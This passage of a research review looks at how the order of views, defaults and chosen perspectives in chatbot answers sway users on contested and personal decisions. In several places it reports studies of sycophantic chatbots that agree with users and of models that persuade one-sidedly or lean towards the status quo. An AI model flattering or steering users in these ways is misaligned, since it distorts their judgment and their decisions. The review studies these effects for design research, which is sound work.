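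Position had no significant effect on whether people intended to consume the product or on whether they supported restrictions. Xu and colleagues suggest that position may be less salient when people consider more consequential questions. If so, it may matter less for the daughter, whose question is highly consequential. However, they planned the sample to detect differences of at least 0.2 standard deviations, and the estimated differences in intentions were about half that size and in the expected direction, so a small effect on intentions remains possible.

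Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked at product reviews. In their preregistered experiment, 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table or garbage bags. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customers' opinions or four reviews by customers, and then whichever of the two they hadn't yet seen. Both the summary and the reviews could be positive or negative. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step, so the researchers could measure how far each source moved them:

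influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × direction of the source,

where the direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. The AI summary had more than twice as much influence when participants read it before the reviews. The coefficients in Wang and colleagues' statistical model imply the following average shifts towards the summary, for a participant with an average rating beforehand.

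| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries may have influenced people more partly because the seller's description had already made the product sound good. In the search experiment, summaries of harms and benefits were about equally persuasive. But if negative points are also more influential in advice, an answer that opened with the dangers of leaving the mother at home could influence the daughter more than one that opened with the comforts of a care home, even though both would favour moving her.

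The customers' reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, people mostly sided with the reviews. The experiment can't show whether this was because real people had written them, because they were more vivid, or because there were four of them. A designer might still try presenting each view in the words of someone who holds it, as Mill recommended for other reasons, to see whether the later views keep more of their influence.

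Participants often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. A source can also change someone's mind without being helpful, so not every mismatch means that a participant misjudged the summary's effect. The imbalance still suggests that asking readers whether the order of an answer swayed them would be a poor way to find out.

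Neither study varied the order of views within one answer. Each of Xu and colleagues' summaries gave only one side, and Wang and colleagues changed the order of two separate sources. The studies' topics were also mostly matters of fact or product quality. A direct test would give people the same multi-perspective answer with its views in different orders, and ask their opinion immediately and a week later. For personal advice, it should also record what they decided to do.

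### Order effects inside the model

The order of sources can affect a chatbot's answer before anyone reads it. When the chatbot searches the web and summarises what it finds, the model receives the articles in a sequence and may rely more on articles in some positions than in others.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of source articles affects a model's summary of them. Ma divided 120 American news articles on abortion into 40 sets of three, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, was told to represent all sides fairly and summarised every set in all six possible orders. Ma then measured how close each summary was in meaning to each article.

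Summaries were most similar to whichever article came first, whatever its position on abortion. The second and third places did not differ. Coming first raised the similarity score by only 0.02 to 0.04, and Ma found no significant effect on two other measures, which track shared wording and whether the article supports the summary's claims. Ma thinks, plausibly, that the model picks up the first article's vocabulary and framing. Nobody checked whether readers would notice the difference or find the summaries slanted.

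*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of opinions on tariffs and AI, seems to contradict this. The researchers had two models summarize 500 or 1,000 of these short comments and scored how well the summaries represented the comment at each position in the list. The scores varied along the list with no consistent pattern. The paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems it identifies, but its appendix doesn't support that claim.

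The two results are compatible because the settings differ so much. In Ma's experiment, each position on abortion appeared in a single long article, so favouring the first article meant favouring its side. In the other study, the same opinions recurred across hundreds of comments. Even if a model gave more weight to the first 50, its summary would probably represent later commenters who made similar points. The researchers also averaged the scores in groups of 20 positions, which would largely hide an advantage limited to the very first comment.

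Grouping the comments by opinion might bring the problem back. Ma cites an earlier study in which researchers sorted social media posts by dialect, and the summaries could then favour whichever dialect came first. A government that gave a model all the supportive responses to a consultation on assisted dying, followed by all the opposing ones, would run the same risk.

A chatbot that reads a few web pages to answer an everyday question is closer to Ma's experiment. The search engine's ranking would influence the model's framing, and the order of views in the finished answer might influence the reader. Shuffling the views in the answer would correct only the effect on the reader. Shuffling the pages before the model reads them would help with the effect on framing, and a developer could also have the model summarise each page separately before combining the summaries. A model that answers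 from its training alone may still tend to present views in the same order.

### Random order, side-by-side layouts and disclosure

Random order is the usual remedy for order effects on ballots, and it would be easier to apply to chatbots, which can draw a new order for every user. It is also better than most fixed rules. Even alphabetical order would put "against" before "for" in every debate, and ordering views by popularity would give the most common one a further advantage.

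Suppose 51% of readers support assisted dying when the case for it comes first, and 49% when it comes second. A fixed order would move public support one point up or down. If a coin toss decides the order for each reader, support settles at 50%, and neither side gains overall. But at least 20,000 people in every million would still hold an opinion that depended on the toss.

How much this matters depends on the question. A democracy can tolerate small errors in individual opinions about assisted dying if they cancel out across millions of voters. But the daughter's decision affects one mother, and showing another family the views in the opposite order does not correct an error in it. Random order is fair to both families because they have the same chance of seeing a particular sequence, but it does not prevent the order from swaying them.

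Randomizing the order of views also has drawbacks. Some views make sense only after others, such as the view that assisted dying should wait until palliative care improves. In personal advice, a good adviser would start with whatever matters most in the particular case, which a random order would not reliably do. Random ordering seems best suited to policy questions where there is no particular reason to put one view first. On those questions, it would also let a company measure the order effect in its own product by comparing what users do after seeing the views in different orders.

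A side-by-side layout might help individual readers more, because they could compare two views point by point. For the care-home question, a table could have a row each for safety, independence, cost and the daughter's own health. There is little evidence that this layout removes primacy. Several of the largest advantages for first place in Miller and Krosnick's study came from the Ohio county that includes Columbus, where voting machines arranged some names across the page as well as down it. People who read English usually start on the left, and a phone may stack the columns anyway.

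Disclosure is the weakest of the three remedies on present evidence. In one of Epstein and Robertson's experiments, the 8.6% of people who noticed that the search results were biased moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Those who noticed may have read the top results more carefully, so this doesn't prove that awareness of bias increases its effect. But Wang and colleagues' participants were also influenced by summaries that they claimed to discount, so scepticism alone may not help much. A note saying "these views are in random order" is honest and would stop readers from taking first place as a recommendation, but they still wouldn't know how far the order had moved them, or in which direction.

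Wang and colleagues suggest showing people the original sources before the summary, or pointing out where the two disagree. A chatbot could adapt this by asking the daughter what matters most to her before it lists any views. It could also offer to go through the views again in reverse order before she decides. Both ideas would need testing and would take more of her time.

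## Experiments on defaults

A default option takes effect when people don't choose, so unlike the order of a list, it affects even people who don't read the options. Employers use defaults to enrol staff in pension schemes, and governments use them to register organ donors. An AI company sets a default when it decides what kind of answer people get if they don't request a particular kind.

### Organ donation

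In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries that treat people as organ donors unless they opt out with countries where donors have to opt in. More than 95% of people counted as donors in most of the opt-out countries, compared with fewer than 30% in the opt-in countries. These countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an experiment.

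Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us* describes an experiment in which 161 people were asked to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state and had to settle their organ donor status. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to be one. Among those who had no default and had to choose, 79% agreed to donate. In this experiment, the non-donor default drew people away from the choice they would otherwise have made, while the donor default changed little.

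The difference in actual donations was much smaller than the difference in registered consent. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that donation rates were about 16% higher under opt-out rules. Hospitals and relatives also influence whether a donation goes ahead, and a default on a form doesn't bind them.

### Why people keep a default

Suppose a hospital tells the daughter that her mother will move to a care home on Friday unless the family objects. The daughter might go along because objecting takes effort. She might also take the default as an implied endorsement, assuming the staff picked the care home because they think it is best. Or she might treat the care home as her reference point. Taking her mother home would then feel like giving up round-the-clock care, and people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

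Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested the second explanation in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), which reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants played the role of policymakers and chose a default. Those who thought people ought to be donors were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen, and they took a donor default as a sign that the policymaker favoured donation.

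The people who inferred a recommendation were therefore often right. Following a default can be a sensible way to take advice, at least when the person who set it knows more and means well. But a company also can't easily set a default without seeming to recommend it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-out default with an opt-in one. The average effect was d = 0.68, on the same scale used for choice overload. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely across the 58 datasets. Forty-six showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

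To compare the three explanations, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would have triggered each one. Effects were larger where the default looked like an endorsement or the status quo, but effort made no significant difference. These ratings are guesses about what participants were thinking, and Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. The effort of opting out of real defaults does sometimes vary. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

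*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample. It reports that defaults helped most when people had to decide quickly, and that the advantage was trivial or absent when they had longer. If this holds more widely, defaults would have more influence on the daughter, whose mother leaves hospital on Friday, than on a student reading about assisted dying.

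### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any options. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Critics replied within months that journals had published the successes and left out many of the failures. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) later re-examined the figure.

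Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work. They also repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study. In the table, "structure" nudges, such as defaults, change the options or how people choose among them. "Information" nudges include labels, and "assistance" nudges include reminders.

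| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work. That is fair for information and assistance nudges but too strong for structure nudges. In the main analysis, the data on structure nudges were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When only the most precise results were included, the data were about three times as likely with an average effect as without one. The corrected estimates are also very uncertain, and none of them is for defaults alone.

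Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Yet they exempt defaults from their scepticism, citing the 2019 meta-analysis. This concession from critics is notable but hardly independent, since Goldstein is one of the critics and Johnson co-wrote the meta-analysis.

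The meta-analysis checked for publication bias. One test suggested that the missing studies had found larger effects, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. But such tests can mislead when results vary this much. A later paper, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, based on only 14 results.

Records from government "nudge units" offer a way around the problem, because they cover everything the units try. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained records from two units, covering 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the units' nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for those in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication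 and small samples, which is a good reason to distrust published averages. But the trials don't show how much defaults achieve in the field, because most of the nudges were letters, emails and similar messages, and hardly any changed a default.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses, with more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of nudges was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the research-methods blog Data Colada objects to averaging such different interventions, and an average across reminders, labels and pension enrolment is indeed a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. A recent review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, not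 on whether they were told about the nudge.

Defaults have held up better than other nudges, but their typical effect is probably smaller than 27 points. They should most affect people who are rushed, have no firm preference and trust whoever set the default.

### What counts as a default in a chatbot

A chatbot's answer format is a default option in the strict sense, because users get it unless they ask for something else. So is the perspective that a model adopts when nobody sets one, although users can't see it on a settings page. A closing recommendation, such as advice to move a parent into a care home, is not a default in this sense, because it takes effect only if the user acts on it.

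| Feature | What happens if the user does nothing | What researchers have measured | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | She gets the company's format | Default effects on forms and purchases | Most users would keep the format they are given |
| Perspective | She gets the model's own leanings | Which options models favour | Users take those leanings for neutral ground |
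| Closing recommendation | Her situation stays as it is | People read defaults as recommendations | A closing sentence has a similar pull |

Defaults influence choices partly because people read them as advice. A chatbot's recommendation can still influence people in this way, since it is explicit advice. But we can't infer how much people follow a chatbot's explicit advice from evidence that they read advice into defaults.

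The daughter's actual default is that her mother stays at home, as she does now. If three balanced paragraphs leave the daughter undecided, the result is the same as if the chatbot had recommended staying. A list can therefore be worded neutrally and still favour the existing arrangement. A chatbot could reduce this effect by asking the daughter what will happen if she hasn't decided by Friday, and whether she can accept that.

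*The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) reports the closest experiment with a chatbot. Its 756 participants first did a simple or a complex task with a chatbot, which then asked them to make a decision adapted from classic experiments on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. After the simple task, the results matched the earlier experiments in two of three scenarios. This suggests that the bias can occur in conversations as well as questionnaires, though not reliably. The experiment used ordinary decisions rather than moral views, and it did not vary whether the chatbot gave a list or a recommendation.

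### Six chatbots and the status quo

Models can themselves favour the status quo. In October 2026, news reports said that six chatbots had backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed but 34% of the time when it was new. The figures come from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) calls it the first paper to test climate advice from language models for this bias.

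ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) uses 24 policy dilemmas, each setting a climate goal against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot says they should not. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it.

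Each chatbot was given every dilemma at each trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This required 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts per chatbot and produced 28,800 responses in all. Another AI model sorted the responses, and one researcher checked a sample by hand. The odds that a chatbot recommended going ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans as for new ones. The ratio calculated from the two averages alone is about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between dilemmas. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on the chatbot, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

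The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating, and they call a similar result for electric cars tentative. The headline percentages therefore describe a particular set of policy dilemmas and are weak evidence of how chatbots advise people in general.

A tendency to say "no" might explain part of the result. In the turbine example, rejecting the new plan and refusing to repeal the old one both mean answering "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this tendency in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models they tested favoured inaction more than people did, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, and also leaned towards "no" when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same choice. Wynes and his co-authors used two phrasings of each dilemma, but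 this would rule out the explanation only if one phrasing reversed the question.

The word "no" is unlikely to explain everything. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models divided a budget between road building and car safety by picking one of four allocations, not by answering yes or no. They still tended to pick whichever allocation the prompt described as the current one.

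In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large sample of Irish adults rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. They rated the same layout lower when it was described as planned than when it was described as already in place. This difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver.

Preferring an existing policy can be reasonable. Repealing a rule has costs, people may have made plans around it, and its survival is weak evidence that it works. But these reasons depend on the policy, and users can't assess them if a model applies them without saying so. This research didn't test assisted dying, but if the same pattern holds there, a model would lean against legalising it in England and towards keeping it legal in Belgium, given the same moral arguments.

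A multi-perspective answer could have this bias without recommending anything. "Supporters must show that safeguards would work" puts the burden of proof on people who want to change the law, while "opponents must show why dying adults should not choose" puts it on people who want to keep it. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to argue for doing something new. That would help users who suspect a bias, but a designer could help all users by testing whether an answer changes when the policy is described as already in force.

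### Choosing a perspective instead of reading a list

Steerable pluralism seems to avoid much of this, because users would choose a perspective and wouldn't have to read views they had already ruled out. But users who don't choose get the default, so the company still decides what they read.

AI companies rarely publish how many users change their settings, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave related figures for ChatGPT in August 2025. When users had to select a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day. After OpenAI launched GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, the figures rose to 24% and 7%. The launch changed more than the default, so the rise can't be attributed to the default alone, but the earlier figures show how few people used a feature they had to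 look for. In an older, informal survey by the designer Jared Spool, fewer than 5% of Microsoft Word users had changed any settings.

People may care more about a model's moral outlook than about its reasoning mode. But if 5% of users chose a perspective and used the chatbot as often as everyone else, the default would still apply to 95% of answers. Steerable pluralism would serve the 5% better, but it wouldn't settle what the other users should see. The users who chose a perspective would probably be unusually confident or politically engaged.

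A company could instead make every new user choose, as Johnson and Goldstein did with their third group. That removes the default, but the company still decides which perspectives to offer and which to list first. Users would also have to choose before they know what they will want to discuss. A user who picks "progressive" with climate policy in mind may not want that setting to shape advice about her mother two years later. Asking when a contested question comes up would work better, although it would interrupt people more often.

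The other worry is that users will choose perspectives that only confirm what they already think. William Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled 91 studies in which people could choose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. People moderately preferred supporting information (average d = 0.36), though many chose to read the other side. A permanent setting could strengthen this preference, because users choose once and then stop seeing what they have excluded.

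Models may add to the problem. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) tested the environmental attitudes of 31 models and found that their answers shifted to mirror the user's stated ideology. Some of this shift is what steering is meant to produce, but it could also lead to the stereotyped answers that Wu and Bodhwani warn about.

People can learn things they didn't expect from a faithful perspective. A Catholic who believes that her church requires every possible treatment would learn that it allows patients to refuse excessively burdensome treatment, even though it forbids deliberately ending a life. She might accept this more readily from her own tradition than from a list of strangers' opinions. Developers could test for such faithfulness by having users misstate their own tradition's teaching and recording how often the model corrects them.

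On this evidence, the safest default is to show several views on policy questions and offer a chosen perspective on request. People who never change the settings would then at least see that others disagree. When a user has chosen a perspective, the answer could name it in the first line and include one serious objection from outside it, which would remind her of a choice she may have made months earlier.

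## Experiments with people who read AI answers to contested questions

Studies of jam displays, ballots and donor forms can only suggest how people respond to a chatbot. Researchers have also run experiments in which people discuss politics or personal dilemmas with an AI model, or read its answers, and then report what they think. Very few of these experiments compared people shown several views with people shown only one, so much of the evidence on multi-perspective answers is indirect.

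### Discussing policy with a chatbot

If a chatbot changes someone's mind about a policy, it may have informed her or manipulated her. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed judging such changes against the changes seen in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after the citizens read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. People who disagree about a policy might still agree that this is a legitimate way to change one's mind about it.

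The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some concerned taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. The rest came from a forum on how chatbots should behave, and a few of those were about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on. The 4,088 US participants each gave their opinions on one topic's proposals and then talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone or to be balanced. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel instead, which shows how much opinions shift when people just answer the same questions twice.

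The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and around 44% of participants said afterwards that their views had changed. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some of the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

The main result is that average support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and it was absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities.

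The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. The rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the conversations but had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls.

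A wider spread may come from undecided people making up their minds rather than from people becoming more entrenched. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 5, 5 and 8. If the two in the middle move to 3 and 7, the standard deviation rises from 2.1 to 2.5, although nobody at either end has moved. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their analysis doesn't confirm this.

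These results are mildly reassuring about the direction in which chatbots influence people. But the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show people changed their minds for similar reasons, and the polls depend on someone's choice of experts and briefing materials. The study also didn't compare balanced answers with one-sided ones, so it can't show whether hearing several views made any difference.

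### Balanced answers compared with one-sided ones

Few randomised experiments make this comparison. For personal advice, the closest is by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They built a neutral chatbot that presented multiple perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and a sycophantic one that supported whatever the user thought. Both had the same instructions about tone and formatting.

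In one of their experiments, 391 people described a personal situation and discussed it with one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). The two chatbots did about equally well on a single score for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07), although only the neutral one was meant to provide several perspectives. Because the score combines the two, the neutral chatbot may have offered more perspectives and less practical advice.

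A three-week study with 1,364 participants compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice, but were not significantly more certain of their views. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People who used the neutral chatbot did not show detectably more intellectual humility, which one might expect several perspectives to encourage. When another 500 people tried both chatbots and a third that challenged the user, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

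A list of perspectives therefore seems to leave people feeling less clear about what to do than flattery does. But feeling clear doesn't help the daughter if the chatbot has only confirmed a mistake. It would be more useful to compare the list with an honest recommendation, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not include.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and increased their confidence. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, in the third experiment these effects came mainly from a one-sided presentation of facts, while the chatbot's validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is the most direct evidence that one-sidedness itself matters. But the experiments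 don't show that a list of views would improve on what chatbots ordinarily say, because standard models had no effect on attitudes.

A neutral answer can also shift people's views. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) compared politically biased models with a neutral one, and even the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals favour. An experiment that uses a neutral model as its only comparison would miss such a shift, so it also needs a group that gets no answer.

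Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how much money to give away, how to invest, and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up making more similar choices than those who hadn't used a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version drew people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chat did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

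Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a lopsided answer can mention considerations the user had overlooked. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, by 0.12 standard deviations on questions without a correct answer. If this carries over to the daughter's question, she may not need an answer that gives every view equal space. A recommendation that also explains the main objections could broaden her thinking and leave her more confident.

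These findings seem to conflict with *DeliberationBench*, where opinions did not converge, but the two studies measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had started on opposite sides, whereas *DeliberationBench* measured the overall spread of opinions, which also rises when undecided people take a side. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were also about money or probabilities, and people may be easier to persuade about these than about politics. However, they found no significant difference between moral and other decisions.

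Studies in which models try to persuade people suggest how much a one-sided answer can shift opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models that argued for a set position. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Xu and colleagues also found that one-sided search summaries shifted attitudes, especially when the summaries appeared at the top of the page, but they didn't test a balanced summary.

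Persuasion depended heavily on information. Each extra factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An answer on assisted dying might give both sides equal space but make five factual claims for one side and one for the other. If the same relationship held within that answer, it would shift opinion towards the first side by about 1.2 points. Designers could check for this imbalance by counting the factual claims that support each view.

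Evidence on understanding is even more limited. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 29 people wrote about whether a company should tell customers about a product defect. Those who had to use AI considered an average of 2.3 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.87 among those who could not use it. They didn't raise significantly more arguments against their own position, and nearly everyone reached similar conclusions. Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

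Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity*, put 16 students into groups of four to discuss climate policy. In one session, an AI system contributed viewpoints missing from the discussion, and in the other it looked for common ground. Fewer students moved further in the direction their group initially leaned when the AI system contributed missing viewpoints. This is a plausible benefit of adding views, but 16 students are too few to establish it.

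None of these experiments tested whether readers could fairly explain a view they reject. None of them followed up with people facing a real decision to see whether a list of perspectives had helped them make one they could stand by.

### When people receive moral advice

When a moral choice is hard, people may want an answer and accept whatever answer they get. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether giving reasons for moral advice makes people more likely to follow it. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

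Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person. The researchers removed the supporting argument for half the participants. They also described the source as either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many participants then judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
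|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were not detectably more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome advice as an easy way out of a dilemma and look for a justification afterwards.

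This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not measure whether participants felt relieved. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from what they would otherwise have thought. Most people in other studies say it is wrong to push the stranger, which suggests that the advice in favour of pushing had most of the effect. Participants also had no personal stake in the trolley dilemma. The daughter knows her mother and will live with the result, so she may pay more attention to reasons, especially if they concern her own family.

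For a user who wants help, a recommendation might lift a burden that a list would leave with her. But if people follow a bare verdict as readily as a reasoned one, adding reasons may not protect them from bad advice. Hills's worry about taking moral conclusions on trust would apply even to users who had read an argument. Reasons are still worth giving, but designers can't assume that the daughter has weighed them.

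Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined which kind of AI adviser people want. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the results to build three advisers for each person. The first recommended the decision that the person's values seemed to favour and argued from those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

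Participants read three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. For each dilemma, they said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched them on both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time.

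Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it is grounded in what they care about. The daughter, for example, might lean towards keeping her mother at home because she puts family first. An adviser who took this approach would tell her that a care home could let her spend her visits as a daughter instead of an exhausted nurse. She could consider this perspective without having to adopt a stranger's values, as she often would with the perspectives in an ordinary list.

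The 40% figure is hard to interpret, however. The other 60% of choices were split between two advisers that recommended the decision participants' values favoured, while only one adviser recommended the alternative. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire and didn't ask people what they would do, so some participants may have picked the "opposite" decision because they agreed with it. The study measured which adviser people preferred, not whether its advice helped them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models that tried to recast an issue in terms of the listener's morality were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

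The preference also faded when Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would use for new tasks, with no adviser clearly ahead. People declined all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, from 12% of cases when they could consult one to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. So people can want advice without wanting to hand over the decision. Someone who asks a chatbot "What would you do?" may want a position to compare with her own, and a list in which no view addresses her situation gives her little help with that.

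### Whether reading both sides hardens opinions

A 1979 experiment gives reason to doubt an assumption behind listing multiple views, which is that people will take opposing arguments seriously when they encounter them. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. All 48 read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't.

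Students on each side thought the study supporting their opinion was more convincing and readily found flaws in the other. This tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits one's existing beliefs is called biased assimilation. The students also reported that reading the two studies had strengthened their opinions. By the same process, an answer that gives the best arguments on both sides of assisted dying could leave readers on each side more convinced of their view, and more confident because they had "considered both sides".

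Later researchers have reproduced the biased judgments more successfully than the polarisation. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students how much their opinions had changed. In 1993, the psychologist Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people reported becoming more extreme, but their ratings after reading were no more extreme than before. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments, published in 2018, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They found no sign that evidence against people's opinions pushed them further in the other direction.

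A simple model shows how people can be biased readers and still move closer together. Let n₁ be the number of arguments for her own side that a reader hasn't heard before, and n₂ the number of new arguments against it. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights she gives to each kind, then

shift towards her own side = w₁n₁ − w₂n₂.

Suppose an answer gives three arguments for each side, and a reader gives opposing arguments half the weight of supporting ones. If all six are new to her, she shifts towards her own side by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and becomes more entrenched. But people usually know the case for their own side better. If all three opposing arguments are new to her but only one supporting argument is, the shift is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and she moves towards her opponents despite her bias. This would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that even a sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together.

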